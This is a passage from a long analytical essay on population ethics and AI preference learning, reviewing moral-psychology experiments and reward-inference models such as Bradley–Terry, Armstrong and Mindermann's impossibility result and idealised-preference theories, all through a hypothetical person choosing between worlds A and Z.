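Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, found much the same with hypothetical retirement investments. They showed 596 Cornell students which of their choices were inconsistent and let them reconsider. On average, the new choices were more consistent with almost all of the axioms.

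These two experiments also measured consistency, and they share a weakness. Explaining a rule to someone and then pointing out that they have broken it hints at what needs fixing. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) says that experiments of this kind involve some "education" or "preaching". But in 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that many people kept breaking one such rule even after reading arguments for it.

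Hinting probably isn't the whole explanation, because Schoenegger and Grodeck also confronted people with the conflicts in their judgements, and those people more often gave up the principle. A more likely reason is that a gamble is usually a means to something else, such as money. Someone who learns that her choices between gambles conflict can change one of them without giving up anything she cares about. But Ruth's judgement that ten billion excellent lives are better than two trillion drab ones may itself be one of the things she cares about most. Economists therefore have some evidence for treating inconsistent choices about pensions as errors, but that evidence does not carry over to the choice between A and Z.

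### Thinking harder about happy and unhappy lives

Dean Spears, who defended the 2021 joint statement on the repugnant conclusion, studied a different intuition, called the asymmetry. Many philosophers have thought that a child's prospect of a miserable life is a reason not to have the child, but that the prospect of a happy life is no reason to have one. In *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, Spears (2019) asked American online workers about a happy couple with two children who are deciding whether to have another. Participants said whether each of several facts would count morally for having the child, count against it, or be irrelevant.

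In two versions of the survey, with 232 and 186 people, about 74 percent said that a very good life would count in favour of having the child and a very bad one against. Only 12.5 percent in the first version and 15.1 percent in the second gave the asymmetric answer, that a very bad life would count against having the child but a very good one would not count in favour. In a further experiment, each participant learned only the quality of the child's life, a number drawn at random from 0 to 10. The better the life, the more people counted it as a reason to have the child, even among lives that were already good.

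Spears also looked for signs that the asymmetry is a quick reaction that disappears with thought. He used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three arithmetic problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first survey, 79.5 percent of people counted both facts as relevant when they saw the miserable life first, but only about 68 percent did when they saw the happy life first. Spears's explanation is that people who call a bad life relevant then ask why a good life wouldn't be. The order mainly affected people who did badly on the test, perhaps because the others made the comparison without prompting.

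In the experiment with random qualities of life, half the participants took the test before the question about the child, to put them in a reflective frame of mind. Their answers depended somewhat more on how good the life would be than the other participants' answers did. The evidence for this is weak, since chance alone would produce a pattern at least that strong about 8 times in 100. The link between test scores and question order in the second survey was about as uncertain. The results are worth taking seriously because they all point in the same direction, but they compare different people and do not show anyone giving up the asymmetry after thinking about it.

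Spears connects his results with the psychologist Joshua Greene's argument that quick moral feelings deserve trust when evolution, culture or personal experience has had a chance to correct them. Nobody has had that kind of practice with the size of the human population, so on this argument people should rely on deliberate reasoning there instead. Greene's account of when to trust quick feelings is persuasive, but people have no more practice at reasoning about populations than at having feelings about them, and they get no feedback that would show when their reasoning goes wrong.

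Brief prompts may not reliably change moral views. Spears took the idea of giving the test first from a 2012 study by Paxton, Ungar and Greene. The Cognitive Science Society's *Consequences and Convictions*, by the moral psychologist Carme Isern-Mas, cites two later attempts to replicate that study as part of the evidence that reflection has no clear or consistent effect on moral judgement. It describes two further experiments with a stronger design.

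Participants gave their views on seven real controversies in bioethics, including abortion. A week later they reflected briefly on the consequences of one of them, then gave their views on all seven again. Those who reflected on abortion considered at what stage of pregnancy a fetus can feel pain. The other six issues showed how much people's answers drift in a week without such reflection, a comparison that none of the population studies included.

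In the first experiment, views on the chosen issue moved in a progressive direction. In the second, which had more participants, they moved equally often in progressive and conservative directions, and consensus did not grow. The experiments measured change directly, in the same people's views, but participants answered immediately after reflecting, so the results don't show how long a change lasts. Reflection can also affect individuals without producing an overall shift. If a fact about fetal pain strengthens one person's opposition to abortion and weakens another's, the two changes cancel out in the average.

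### Philosophers and the order of cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested whether people with more training settle on the same answer however a question is presented. They studied 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

Participants judged versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people from a runaway railway car by causing the death of one. In the "switch" case, the person diverts the car onto a side track, where it kills one man. In the "push" case, the person shoves a man into its path. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Half read instructions to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. This group typically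 spent 98 seconds on the first case, while the others spent 49.

People gave diverting the car a mean rating of 3.2 when they saw it first, and 4.2 when they saw it after a case like pushing. When diverting came first, 24 percent rated it and pushing as equally good or bad, compared with 45 percent when it came second. The order of the cases affected philosophers as much as everyone else, including those who said they were experts on the problem and those who said they had held a stable opinion about it before the experiment.

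Reflection made people less likely to treat the two cases alike, with 39 percent doing so compared with 54 percent of those given no special instructions. But it did not detectably reduce how much their judgements depended on which case they saw first, although the study was large enough to have a 95 percent chance of detecting even a small reduction.

The wording of a problem had an even larger effect. Participants considered a hypothetical disaster that threatened hundreds of lives and chose between a certain outcome and a gamble. Among philosophers, 79 percent chose the gamble when the options described how many people would die, compared with 32 percent when equivalent options described how many would be saved. Again, reflection made no detectable difference.

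Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised, and they still suspect that people with enough expertise would resist such effects. They acknowledge that some responses to wording could be rational, for example if people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". But then wording should have affected answers to the second problem as strongly as answers to the first. Its effect was weaker on the second because people's answers to the first carried over. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a later guest post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, reports that other research has since confirmed that philosophers are subject to order effects.

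The experiment measured how much people's judgements depend on the order of the cases. After a minute and a half of thought, people who saw the cases in different orders still judged them differently. This is some evidence that people did not already have a fixed answer, at least about the switch case, whose rating moved much more than the rating for pushing. But the experiment did not follow anyone afterwards, and a minute and a half is too short to rule out that longer thought would bring their judgements together.

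### How sure people are of their own choices

None of the experiments on population ethics asked participants how confident they were, though economists have begun to measure this for other decisions. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) asked people how unsure they were about which decision was best for them by their own standards. They studied risky choices, beliefs about probabilities, and forecasts of quantities such as inflation. A large fraction of participants reported some uncertainty, Enke and Graeber write in a VoxEU article, and those who were unsure in one kind of task tended to be unsure in others.

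People who were unsure treated likely and unlikely outcomes as more alike than they were, and their answers moved towards the middle of the range. This suggests another explanation for the results of Studies 3c and 3d. Reflection may only have made people less sure, which moved their answers towards 4. Most of the changes fit this explanation, because most of the quick answers were below 4 and rose.

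But growing doubt doesn't explain three of the comparisons, in which the quick answers already favoured the better total and reflective participants gave answers further from 4. The clearest example is the first row of the table, where the mean rose from 4.79 to 5.04. These differences are small, and Caviola and colleagues did not test them individually, so growing doubt may still account for part of the effect. Asking participants how sure they were would have done much to settle the question.

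Uncertainty also makes people easier to influence. In *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, Enke and Graeber studied choices between earlier and later payments and found that people who were nervous about making a mistake were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. They also argue that uncertainty helps to explain hyperbolic discounting, the pattern that Evans and colleagues' program treated as temptation. If the same holds for moral questions, Ruth would have been more open to persuasion after two weeks of thought than on the first afternoon. However, these experiments measured confidence at one point in time, so they do not show whether reflection raises or lowers it.

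### Experiments still to be done

None of the studies described here tracked people's views on population ethics over time. The longest gap between two answers to the same moral question was one week, in the bioethics experiments, and participants did the reflection after that week. Reinstein reported that searches had found no later research building on Caviola and colleagues' work.

In a better test, researchers would lead people who prefer A through Huemer's argument. Some participants would see A+ first, and others would start with an objection to it. They would all rank the three worlds, with the option of saying they cannot rank a pair, and state their confidence in each ranking. Researchers would ask them again after a day, a month and a year. A comparison group would answer the same questions without hearing the argument, since people's answers drift anyway.

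The different orders would show whether people who start out alike reach the same answer, and the later interviews would show whether they keep it. If most of them returned to their original answer within a month, an observer who recorded their preferences straight after the argument would have recorded views that most of them soon abandoned.

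## Inferring a reward function from an undecided person

A psychologist can simply report that people's answers changed, but a reward inference program has to turn those answers into numbers. Most such programs use the same formula or a close variant of it.

### The standard model of choice

The formula links what Ruth wants to how often she picks each world:

probability of choosing Z = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × (R(Z) − R(A))))

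Here R(Z) and R(A) are her rewards for the two worlds, and exp is the exponential function. The number b measures how reliably her choices follow reward. If b is 0, she picks at random, and if b is large, she almost always picks the world with the higher reward. When the rewards are equal, she picks each world half the time, whatever b is.

People who train language models on human comparisons call this the Bradley–Terry model, and in inverse reinforcement learning it is called Boltzmann rationality. It is appealing because it tolerates mistakes. When Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, they looked for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour beat every alternative by a margin, according to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The formula above drops that requirement, so it can describe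 someone who occasionally picks the worse option.

To infer the difference in reward from choices, we divide the share of choices for Z by the share for A and take the natural logarithm. This gives b × (R(Z) − R(A)), the difference scaled by b. Suppose Ruth's friend asks her many questions like the one about A and Z, changing the details so that she can't just repeat herself. She picks the larger population 20 percent of the time before she hears the argument about A+ and 60 percent of the time afterwards.

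| Answers used | Share choosing Z | Scaled difference in reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the argument | 20% | ln(0.20 / 0.80) ≈ −1.39 |
| After the argument | 60% | ln(0.60 / 0.40) ≈ +0.41 |
| Equal numbers of both | 40% | ln(0.40 / 0.60) ≈ −0.41 |

A program that pools the two sets infers a mild preference for A. Ruth didn't hold that view at either time, since she first leaned towards A much more strongly and later leaned towards Z. The estimate also depends on how many questions her friend asks before and after the argument. If he asks three times as many after it as before, the pooled share of Z is 50 percent, the scaled difference is 0, and the program treats her as indifferent. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the general point that when people don't decide in the way the model assumes, the fitted reward is still well defined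 but need not be the person's own.

The formula also fixes only the product of b and the difference in reward, so a figure of −1.39 could mean a large difference and careless choices, or a small difference and careful ones. Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the difference unchanged, so choices can't reveal that amount. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity for sequences of actions. If someone gets a bonus for entering a situation and loses it when she leaves, her behaviour stays the same, so no record of it can show whether the bonus was there. These ambiguities are minor for Ruth's choice, because none of them turns a preference for A into a preference for Z as long as b is positive.

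Perhaps the program could keep one fixed reward function and let b change instead. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) presents a method that learns rewards and reliability together, with reliability depending on the context, to allow for raters with different expertise. If we do the same for Ruth and don't let b fall below zero, no fixed difference in reward fits both halves of her record, because she mostly chose A before the argument and mostly chose Z after it. The best fit is that she prefers A and answered at random after the argument. This fits best only because 20 percent, her rate of choosing Z before the argument, is further from an even split than 60 percent, her rate after it. The quality of the argument has no effect on the result. Had she picked Z 40 percent of the time before and 80 percent after, the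 best fit would have been that she preferred Z and had answered at random before the argument.

### Four people who each pick Z half the time

Imagine that Iris, Carl, Uma and Noor each pick Z on half of the questions. Iris is indifferent and would happily toss a coin. Carl is torn, and picks Z when he thinks about total welfare and A when he thinks about how good the lives are. Uma hasn't finished working out what her principles imply, so she guesses. Noor has no preference between the worlds, but she has to answer, so she picks arbitrarily.

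The scaled difference is 0 for all four, but a reward function that scores the two worlds equally is correct only for Iris.

The small-improvement test could in principle pick out Iris, because she should prefer a slightly better A, but noise in her choices makes that preference hard to detect. If an extra point of welfare in A shifts her scaled difference by 0.1, she picks Z 47.5 percent of the time instead of 50, and her friend would need about 3,000 answers to detect the change reliably. Carl's choices could also shift by that much if the question happened to remind him of happy lives.

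Something similar happens when people rate chatbot replies. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 44 cases in which a person had scored the same exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They attributed 57 percent of these cases to "non-attitudes", where the rater had no real opinion. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100. Another 32 percent looked like preferences formed on the spot. For example, one rater gave both an 87 and a 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which the rater could reasonably have seen as balanced or as evasive.

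The researchers sorted the cases by their own reading of the content and started from inconsistent ratings, so the percentages don't show how common either kind is in general. Their argument about the standard model is stronger. They accept that someone who picks one answer in 75 percent of contexts may have a weak preference that is worth learning from, but the formula can't distinguish that person from someone whose answers vary because they have no underlying preference.

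Results are similar when people answer the same moral questions twice. In the two studies reported in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), stability over time averaged 80 to 90 percent, but stability within the same person was only about 5 to 7 percent higher than stability between different people. Much of the agreement may therefore come from questions that, unlike Ruth's, nearly everyone answers alike.

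### Separating what people want from how they decide

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong argued that learning algorithms alone can't resolve a conflict like Ruth's. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a "planner", which is whatever turns wants into actions, including every bias and lapse. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they assume it already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching more would add nothing.

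Even then, any reward function fits the behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores rewards and produces exactly that behaviour. So a complete record of Ruth's choices is compatible with her wanting A, wanting Z, or wanting everyone in both worlds to suffer.

The natural reply is that we should prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and they find three absurd explanations that are about as short as any can be:

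- The person wants nothing and merely carries out the behaviour.
- She wants, at each moment, precisely the action she takes.
- She wants anything except that action, and always does what she likes least.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour, and any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate that description. A realistic account of a human being is probably much longer, because it would have to include details such as how far an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic account is longer but don't prove it.

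They also show that every explanation of a person's behaviour can be reversed. If we flip the sign of all her rewards and suppose that she reliably picks what she likes least, the behaviour stays the same. The reversed explanation is barely longer, so we can't use simplicity to tell her values from their exact opposite. The stakes are high because, whatever a system does, its conduct is at least half as bad as the worst it could have done under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

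There are two obvious objections to this theorem. The first is that one could invent a programming language in which the person's true values have a very short description. The theorem excludes this only by requiring a "reasonable" language, which nobody knows how to define precisely. I think most readers will find the second objection more pressing, which is that people work out what their friends want every day and largely agree with one another about it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people do this. They conclude that people must share what they call "normative assumptions" about what humans want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions did not come from observing behaviour.

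In Ruth's case, the trouble arises even if we consider only sensible explanations. Either a neat argument misled her about Z or, as Huemer would say, large numbers misled her about A. Neither explanation is clearly simpler.

### Biases that researchers assume and biases that programs learn

One way forward is to state the assumptions explicitly, as Evans and colleagues did for the diner who gives in to donuts. Apart from the false beliefs and temptation they built in, she follows the standard choice formula, with a utility function that never changes. The program's answer depends on what they thought likely beforehand. When they gave less initial weight to very noisy choices, it gave a higher probability that she prefers the café.

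Nobody can list every human bias, so in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to have a program learn them. A wrong guess about a bias can be harmful. In their example, a student starts a paper a month early and still misses the deadline after several late nights. A program that attributes this to short-sightedness might infer that she enjoys writing at night and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

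Because they knew of the impossibility result, they assumed that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and that either she is close to rational or the program already knows what she wants in some of the tasks. They tested this on simulated agents moving around small grids, some of which were short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation. They measured how much of the available reward a planner would collect if it used the inferred rewards.

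On average across twelve kinds of agent, the program that first studied tasks with known rewards collected 89.5 percent of the available reward, and the one that started by assuming near-rationality collected about 86 percent. A program that assumed random error collected 79.7 percent, and one that assumed perfect rationality collected 67.0 percent. The 86 percent result depended almost entirely on the near-rational starting point, since it fell to roughly zero when Shah and colleagues removed that assumption.

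Learning the biases also had a drawback, because the neural network only approximated planning. With a perfectly rational agent, inference reached 98.1 percent using an exact planner, against about 87 percent for the learning methods. But inference with the exact planner fell to 8.7 percent once the agent made random errors. The researchers ran every experiment in simulation, with rewards they had fixed in advance.

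These assumptions are fairly harmless for an agent on a grid, but each presupposes something about what Ruth wants. If she decides about populations as she decides about gambles, she probably wants to be consistent and should give up A. Yet people who had to choose between a principle and a case in population ethics more often gave up the principle. If she is close to rational, someone has to decide whether rationality means following her principles to Z or keeping a firm judgement despite an argument against it. And to train a program on cases where her rewards are known, someone must already have settled what she wants in cases of this kind.

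Ruth's own opinion of her reasoning isn't a neutral substitute, because arguments can change it. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that when Slovic and Tversky gave people arguments about a paradox in choices between gambles, some changed their minds about which answer was rational. A programmer who models Ruth's recoil from Z as a lapse is agreeing with Huemer, whereas modeling the donut as a lapse doesn't impose much, since nearly everyone, including the diner, agrees that it was one.

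### People who are still learning what they want

Most of this work assumes that the person already knows her rewards but acts on them imperfectly. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption. In its everyday example, a robot helps someone who is trying out different ways to arrange her desk. If the robot treats each arrangement as a sign of what she likes, it will mistake arrangements she is only testing for ones she prefers.

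The formal version is a game with several slot machines. Each has a fixed chance of paying out, which the person doesn't know. In each round she asks for a machine, and the robot chooses which one to play, possibly overruling her. She sees the payout, but the robot sees only her requests and has to infer from them which machine is best for her.

Chan and colleagues proved that the robot can help under quite weak conditions. If the person most often asks for the machine that has paid best so far, a robot that occasionally tries every machine and otherwise follows her most frequent request will eventually settle on the best one. But if the robot assumes she already knows what she wants, both can get stuck. After some early bad luck, she may stop asking for a good machine, and the robot then copies her, so neither tries that machine again.

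Simulations with four machines and 50 rounds supported this. One simulated person used a crude strategy. She asked for the same machine again if it had just paid out and switched if it hadn't. The robot raised her total by 3.75 payouts when it modeled her strategy correctly, but lowered it by 1.97 when it assumed that she knew her preferences and made random errors. With the correct model, the robot could help her easily because her requests revealed each payout exactly, and she did almost as well as the best unassisted strategy.

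*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) extended the idea to people who are also learning how their surroundings work. In its simplest example, a person presses one of two buttons and gets an apple or a banana. Suppose the buttons don't affect which fruit she gets. If she knows this, she presses them at random, and an observer learns nothing about her tastes. If she doesn't, she repeats the press that brought her favourite fruit and abandons the one that didn't, so an observer can infer which fruit she prefers from how her behaviour changes.

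On a small grid with 25 possible reward functions, Giles and Chan found that learners revealed more about their reward function than experienced agents did when choices were noisy, and less when choices were reliable. When the program mistook a learner for an expert, it gave the true reward function a probability barely above the initial 4 percent, even after 181 demonstrations. Getting the details of the learning process wrong usually made the inference much less inaccurate than this.

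In both models, the machines' payouts come from a fixed reward function, which the person samples. That fits Stuart Russell and the durian. It might also fit Ruth if her feelings about A and Z are evidence of values she already has, as Wentworth and Lorell propose, and her later answers could then be treated as better informed. But if thinking about A+ changed how much each world appeals to her, the machines' payouts changed while she was playing, and neither model allows for that. A robot that tried out machines on her behalf would be showing her arguments, which could change the preferences it was trying to measure.

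### What hard decisions reveal

Laidlaw and Russell (2021) concluded in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that people reveal more about their preferences when they are unsure, which sounds encouraging for Ruth's case. For example, if officials deciding whether to quarantine travellers have a perfectly accurate test result for each one, they all make the same decisions, and nobody can tell the cautious officials from the permissive ones. If they know only the travellers' symptoms, a cautious official might quarantine someone with a 10 percent chance of infection, while a permissive one might wait until the chance is 60 percent.

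Let c be the loss from quarantining a healthy person and 1 − c the loss from releasing an infected one. The official does best to quarantine whenever the probability of infection is at least c, so an observer can infer c from the probability at which her decisions switch. Laidlaw and Russell showed that if the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. If the official always knew who was infected, no number of decisions would be enough. They also showed that c can often be recovered when she ignores some of the evidence.

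The official is uncertain about the facts. She may have no idea whether a traveller is infected and still know exactly how bad each mistake would be. Ruth has the numbers for both worlds but doesn't know how to weigh them. Her friend could still use the method, keeping A as it is and varying the population of Z until she switches. If she had a fixed exchange rate between population size and quality of life, he would find it. Laidlaw and Russell's c is a single number that doesn't change, but an argument could move Ruth's switching point from one day to the next, and someone with no determinate preference might not answer consistently over a wide range of populations.

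*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) cites psychological evidence that people form preferences in unfamiliar situations by making decisions in them, and warns that this can seriously impair attempts to model those preferences. It distinguishes such preferences from deeper moral values, such as caring more about equality than efficiency, which might be steadier. Ruth, however, is undecided about her deeper values too.

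### Inferring values from other values

If Ruth's choices about A and Z are uninformative, a program might try to infer her preference from other things she cares about. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that people do this all the time. You have never seen Emmanuel Macron's cousin react to a scorpion, but you can be confident that the cousin would not want one in the bedroom, because it threatens things that nearly everyone values.

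The method follows chains of means and ends. Miriam wants a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid flu. Suppose she rates having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that vaccination cuts her risk from 30 percent to 10 percent. Her expected value is −10 with the vaccination and −30 without it, so the vaccination is worth 20 to her. In de Font-Reaulx's formula, an outcome's total value is its value for its own sake plus the change in expected value it produces by making other outcomes more or less likely. An ordinary utility function would show that Miriam values the vaccination but not why, so it would not help a program predict how she would feel about a new drug that reduced her risk of flu in the same way.

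This looks useful for outcomes that nobody has experienced, including most catastrophes, where people's basic concerns all support the same preference. A similar method might work for Tom, who accepts Huemer's premises and has no feelings about A. A program could predict that he will prefer Z before he reaches that conclusion himself, although it would be following logical links rather than causal ones.

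Ruth's belief that more good is better than less would lead a program to infer that she prefers Z, but her conviction that excellent lives matter in a way that drab ones can't make up for would lead it to infer that she prefers A. Neither belief is a means to the other, so the formula can't weigh them without the value of each for its own sake as an input.

De Font-Reaulx takes a person's value to be how she would judge an outcome if she encountered it, so people can value things they have never thought about. This account covers Ruth only if she would judge Z the same way whenever she encountered it. The paper leaves open the related question of whether an AI system should help someone smoke if he wants to only because he wrongly thinks smoking is harmless. Most people would have a view about the smoker, but it is harder to say what the corrected belief would be in Ruth's case.

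### Timing people's answers

Several recent papers also infer reward from the time a person takes to choose, which is easy to record. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses a model from psychology in which evidence for one option or the other builds up unevenly until it reaches a threshold and the person answers. The larger the difference in reward, the faster the evidence builds up on average. If we ignore the timing, this is exactly the Bradley–Terry model.

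Response times help most when preferences are strong, as *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) found. If someone picks the same option 99 times out of 100, her choices reveal little about how much she prefers it, but her speed gives a better idea. Sawarni and colleagues later proved that, for simple reward functions, the error of the usual method grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their method grows far more slowly. *ResponseRank* (2025) also uses response times to learn how strong preferences are. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model can't always adapt to a new kind of person from choices alone, and that adding response times removes this limitation. The proof assumes that everyone of a given kind shares one fixed set of reward parameters.

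Response times add little to what we can infer about an undecided person's reward function. In Sawarni and colleagues' model, with the threshold held fixed, the difference in reward between Z and A equals the average choice, counting Z as +1 and A as −1, divided by the average time. If Ruth picks each world equally often, her average choice is 0, so the inferred difference is also 0, however long she takes. Only a higher threshold can explain a long delay in this model, and a higher threshold represents greater caution.

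So the model still infers equal rewards for A and Z both for Iris, who shrugs and answers at once, and for Carl, who agonises for an hour. A better model might use their response times. But it would have to allow that people can be slow because they have powerful reasons on both sides, not only because they see little difference between the options.

### Letting people decline to choose

A simpler change is to stop requiring an answer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* criticises the usual practice of making people state a preference between every pair of options, because a fully rational person who can't compare two of them may then seem to reason badly. Her arbitrary answers would show up as a low b in the formula.

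*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) treats "I can't compare these" as a different answer from "they are equally good", and represents a person who can't compare options by a set of utility functions that can disagree. It also cites a 2022 experiment in which people who could put off a choice were more consistent than people who had to make one. A model with incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than the standard rational model did. The experiment is good evidence that forced choices create some of the inconsistency that researchers treat as noise, but it doesn't show why people put off choosing. Earlier studies found that people do so more when options conflict, which would describe Carl, but also when options are about equally attractive, which would describe Iris.

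The answers people are least sure of have an outsized influence on the inferred reward function. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of chatbot responses and explain their choices. On some trials, the page where they wrote their explanation secretly displayed the response they had rejected. They failed to notice the swap 91 percent of the time, and often defended the rejected response. They may have forgotten two unfamiliar pieces of text, so this is weak evidence that they had no preference. Wu then trained reward models on data with some of the labels reversed. Reversing the labels on the 30 percent of pairs that were the closest calls damaged the models far more than reversing them on the 30 percent that were clearest. A box marked "can't compare" would keep some of these doubtful answers out of the data.

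*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) objects that the box presupposes that people can reliably tell options they can't compare from options they are unsure about or indifferent between. After two weeks, Ruth knew that her case wasn't like Iris's, but she could not have said whether it was like Carl's, Uma's or Noor's.

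## Preferences after ideal reflection as the target

No record of Ruth's choices, answering times or refusals shows which of her answers an AI system should act on. Many philosophers and alignment researchers would instead use her idealised preference, meaning what she would prefer after reflecting under specified good conditions. People already correct each other's wishes this way. If a friend who wants gin is about to drink petrol by mistake, we stop her because she wouldn't want the glass if she knew what was in it. Ruth's case is harder because someone has to say what good reflection would be for her, and it may not lead to one answer.

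### Reflective equilibrium

Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, trace the best-known account of good reflection to Nelson Goodman, who proposed it in the 1950s, and John Rawls, who named it in 1971. On this account, a person starts with her own judgements and, when they clash with her principles, changes whichever she is less willing to keep.

Ruth might start by judging that A is better than Z, that A+ is better than A, that Z is better than A+, and that adding people with good lives is better than adding people who live in torment. Her principles are Huemer's three premises: benign addition, the principle about equality and higher totals, and transitivity. She sees that these principles rule out her judgement that A is better than Z.

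Suppose she keeps that judgement and drops benign addition. She must then also give up her view that A+ is better than A, and she needs a new theory. She rejects the average view, which would favour A, because it can rank adding tormented people above adding people with good lives. She next tries the critical-level theory with a level of 5, which ranks A first and puts A+, worth about −8.8 trillion, just below Z. If she can accept that this theory also ranks some worlds full of torment above Z, her views are consistent and she can stop deliberating.

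Suppose instead that she keeps all three principles and gives up her judgement about A. She adopts the total view, which ranks Z first, A+ second and A last, and she attributes her old reaction to the difficulty of imagining trillions of people. These views also fit together.

Ruth could therefore settle on either set of views, and neither gives her a reason to move to the other. Most participants in Schoenegger and Grodeck's experiment would probably have kept the judgement about A, but that doesn't show they would be right to keep it, and Huemer would call it a mistake. The philosopher Norman Daniels proposed a wider equilibrium that also includes background theories. Ruth could then consider psychological evidence about how people react to large numbers, but she would still have to decide how much it discredits her reaction.

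Reflection may fail to settle on one answer even when a person's starting point is fixed, because the method leaves some choices open. Brun and colleagues describe computer simulations by Andreas Freivogel in which one person's reflection often, but not always, led to a unique end point. People who started from different views reached the same end point much less often. Reflection did bring their positions closer together and made them less likely to be incompatible. Freivogel doesn't see the remaining differences as a defect, since several positions may be equally justified. That is a reasonable view of justification, but it doesn't help someone who needs a single reward function for Ruth.

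Folke Tersman, another philosopher they discuss, suggests a way to reduce disagreement. If Ruth learns that equally careful people reject one of her judgements, she should stop using it as a starting point. Tersman accepts the drawback that a person with fewer starting judgements has less basis for choosing between rival theories. Careful people dispute both Ruth's judgement about A and benign addition, so setting both aside would leave her very little to work with.

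The philosopher Richard Brandt had earlier complained that reflective equilibrium is "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". This is too harsh in general, since Ruth would have learned a good deal about what each position commits her to. But it does explain why she can't use the method to determine whether to trust her reaction to Z.

### Advice from a better-informed self

Other philosophers describe an ideal adviser, a version of the person who knows more and thinks better. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what this adviser would want him to want. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

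David Lewis (1989) held that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible, and he took valuing something to be desiring to desire it. On his account, Ruth should imagine life in A and in Z as vividly as she can and see which world she wants to want. Michael Smith (1994) asked what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational, which includes having desires that fit together well. Smith expected fully rational people to converge on the same desires, while Lewis allowed that people might differ. If Smith is right, Ruth's question about A and Z has one answer, but he gave no way to check this without becoming fully rational.

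David Velleman (1988) objected that there is no neutral way to make facts vivid. A person can learn the same fact from a sentence, a photograph or a graph, and each may move her differently. Ruth might dislike Z if she pictures one drab kitchen, but come to like it if she pictures two trillion lit windows. Both pictures could be accurate, and requiring "full information" doesn't determine which one she should use.

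David Sobel (1994) doubted that one adviser could know what very different lives are like. Part of the experience of growing up in an Amish community is not knowing other ways of living, so an adviser who remembers city life can't experience it properly. Her memory could be erased between lives and fully restored at the end, but there is no obvious reason to trust a judgement made under such strange conditions. Sobel also worried that the adviser might see our ordinary lives as we see severe brain damage, and wish us dead. This worry is acute for Z, since someone who has known life at welfare 100 may be a poor judge of whether life at welfare 1 is worth having.

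Connie Rosati (1995) questioned the adviser's authority. Ruth would have to change a great deal to take in so much information, and she could reasonably ask why the resulting person's wishes should count as her own.

A defender can reply that the adviser needs only the facts that bear on the choice. This works for Lonnie, who needs only one fact about dehydration, from which any sensible version of him would draw the same conclusion. For Ruth, the relevant facts include what it is like to live at welfare 1, which is where Velleman's and Sobel's objections apply. The defender could also imagine many advisers, each informed in a different way, and follow whatever they agree on. They would probably agree that a world full of torment is worse than A, but may well disagree about Z, and then someone would have to choose a voting rule.

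### Choosing how to idealise

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was sympathetic to this kind of theory, argues that choosing a reflection procedure is itself a choice about values. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the universe with intricate patterns of light and can't explain why in terms the present Carlsmith would understand. This being says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith stipulates that he would agree if he went through the same enhancement. But he would also agree after sufficiently thorough brainwashing, so his later agreement can't show which procedures are good.

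Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who learns of this effect has to decide whether good reflection includes reading the novel, knowing that if she read it, she would then approve of having done so.

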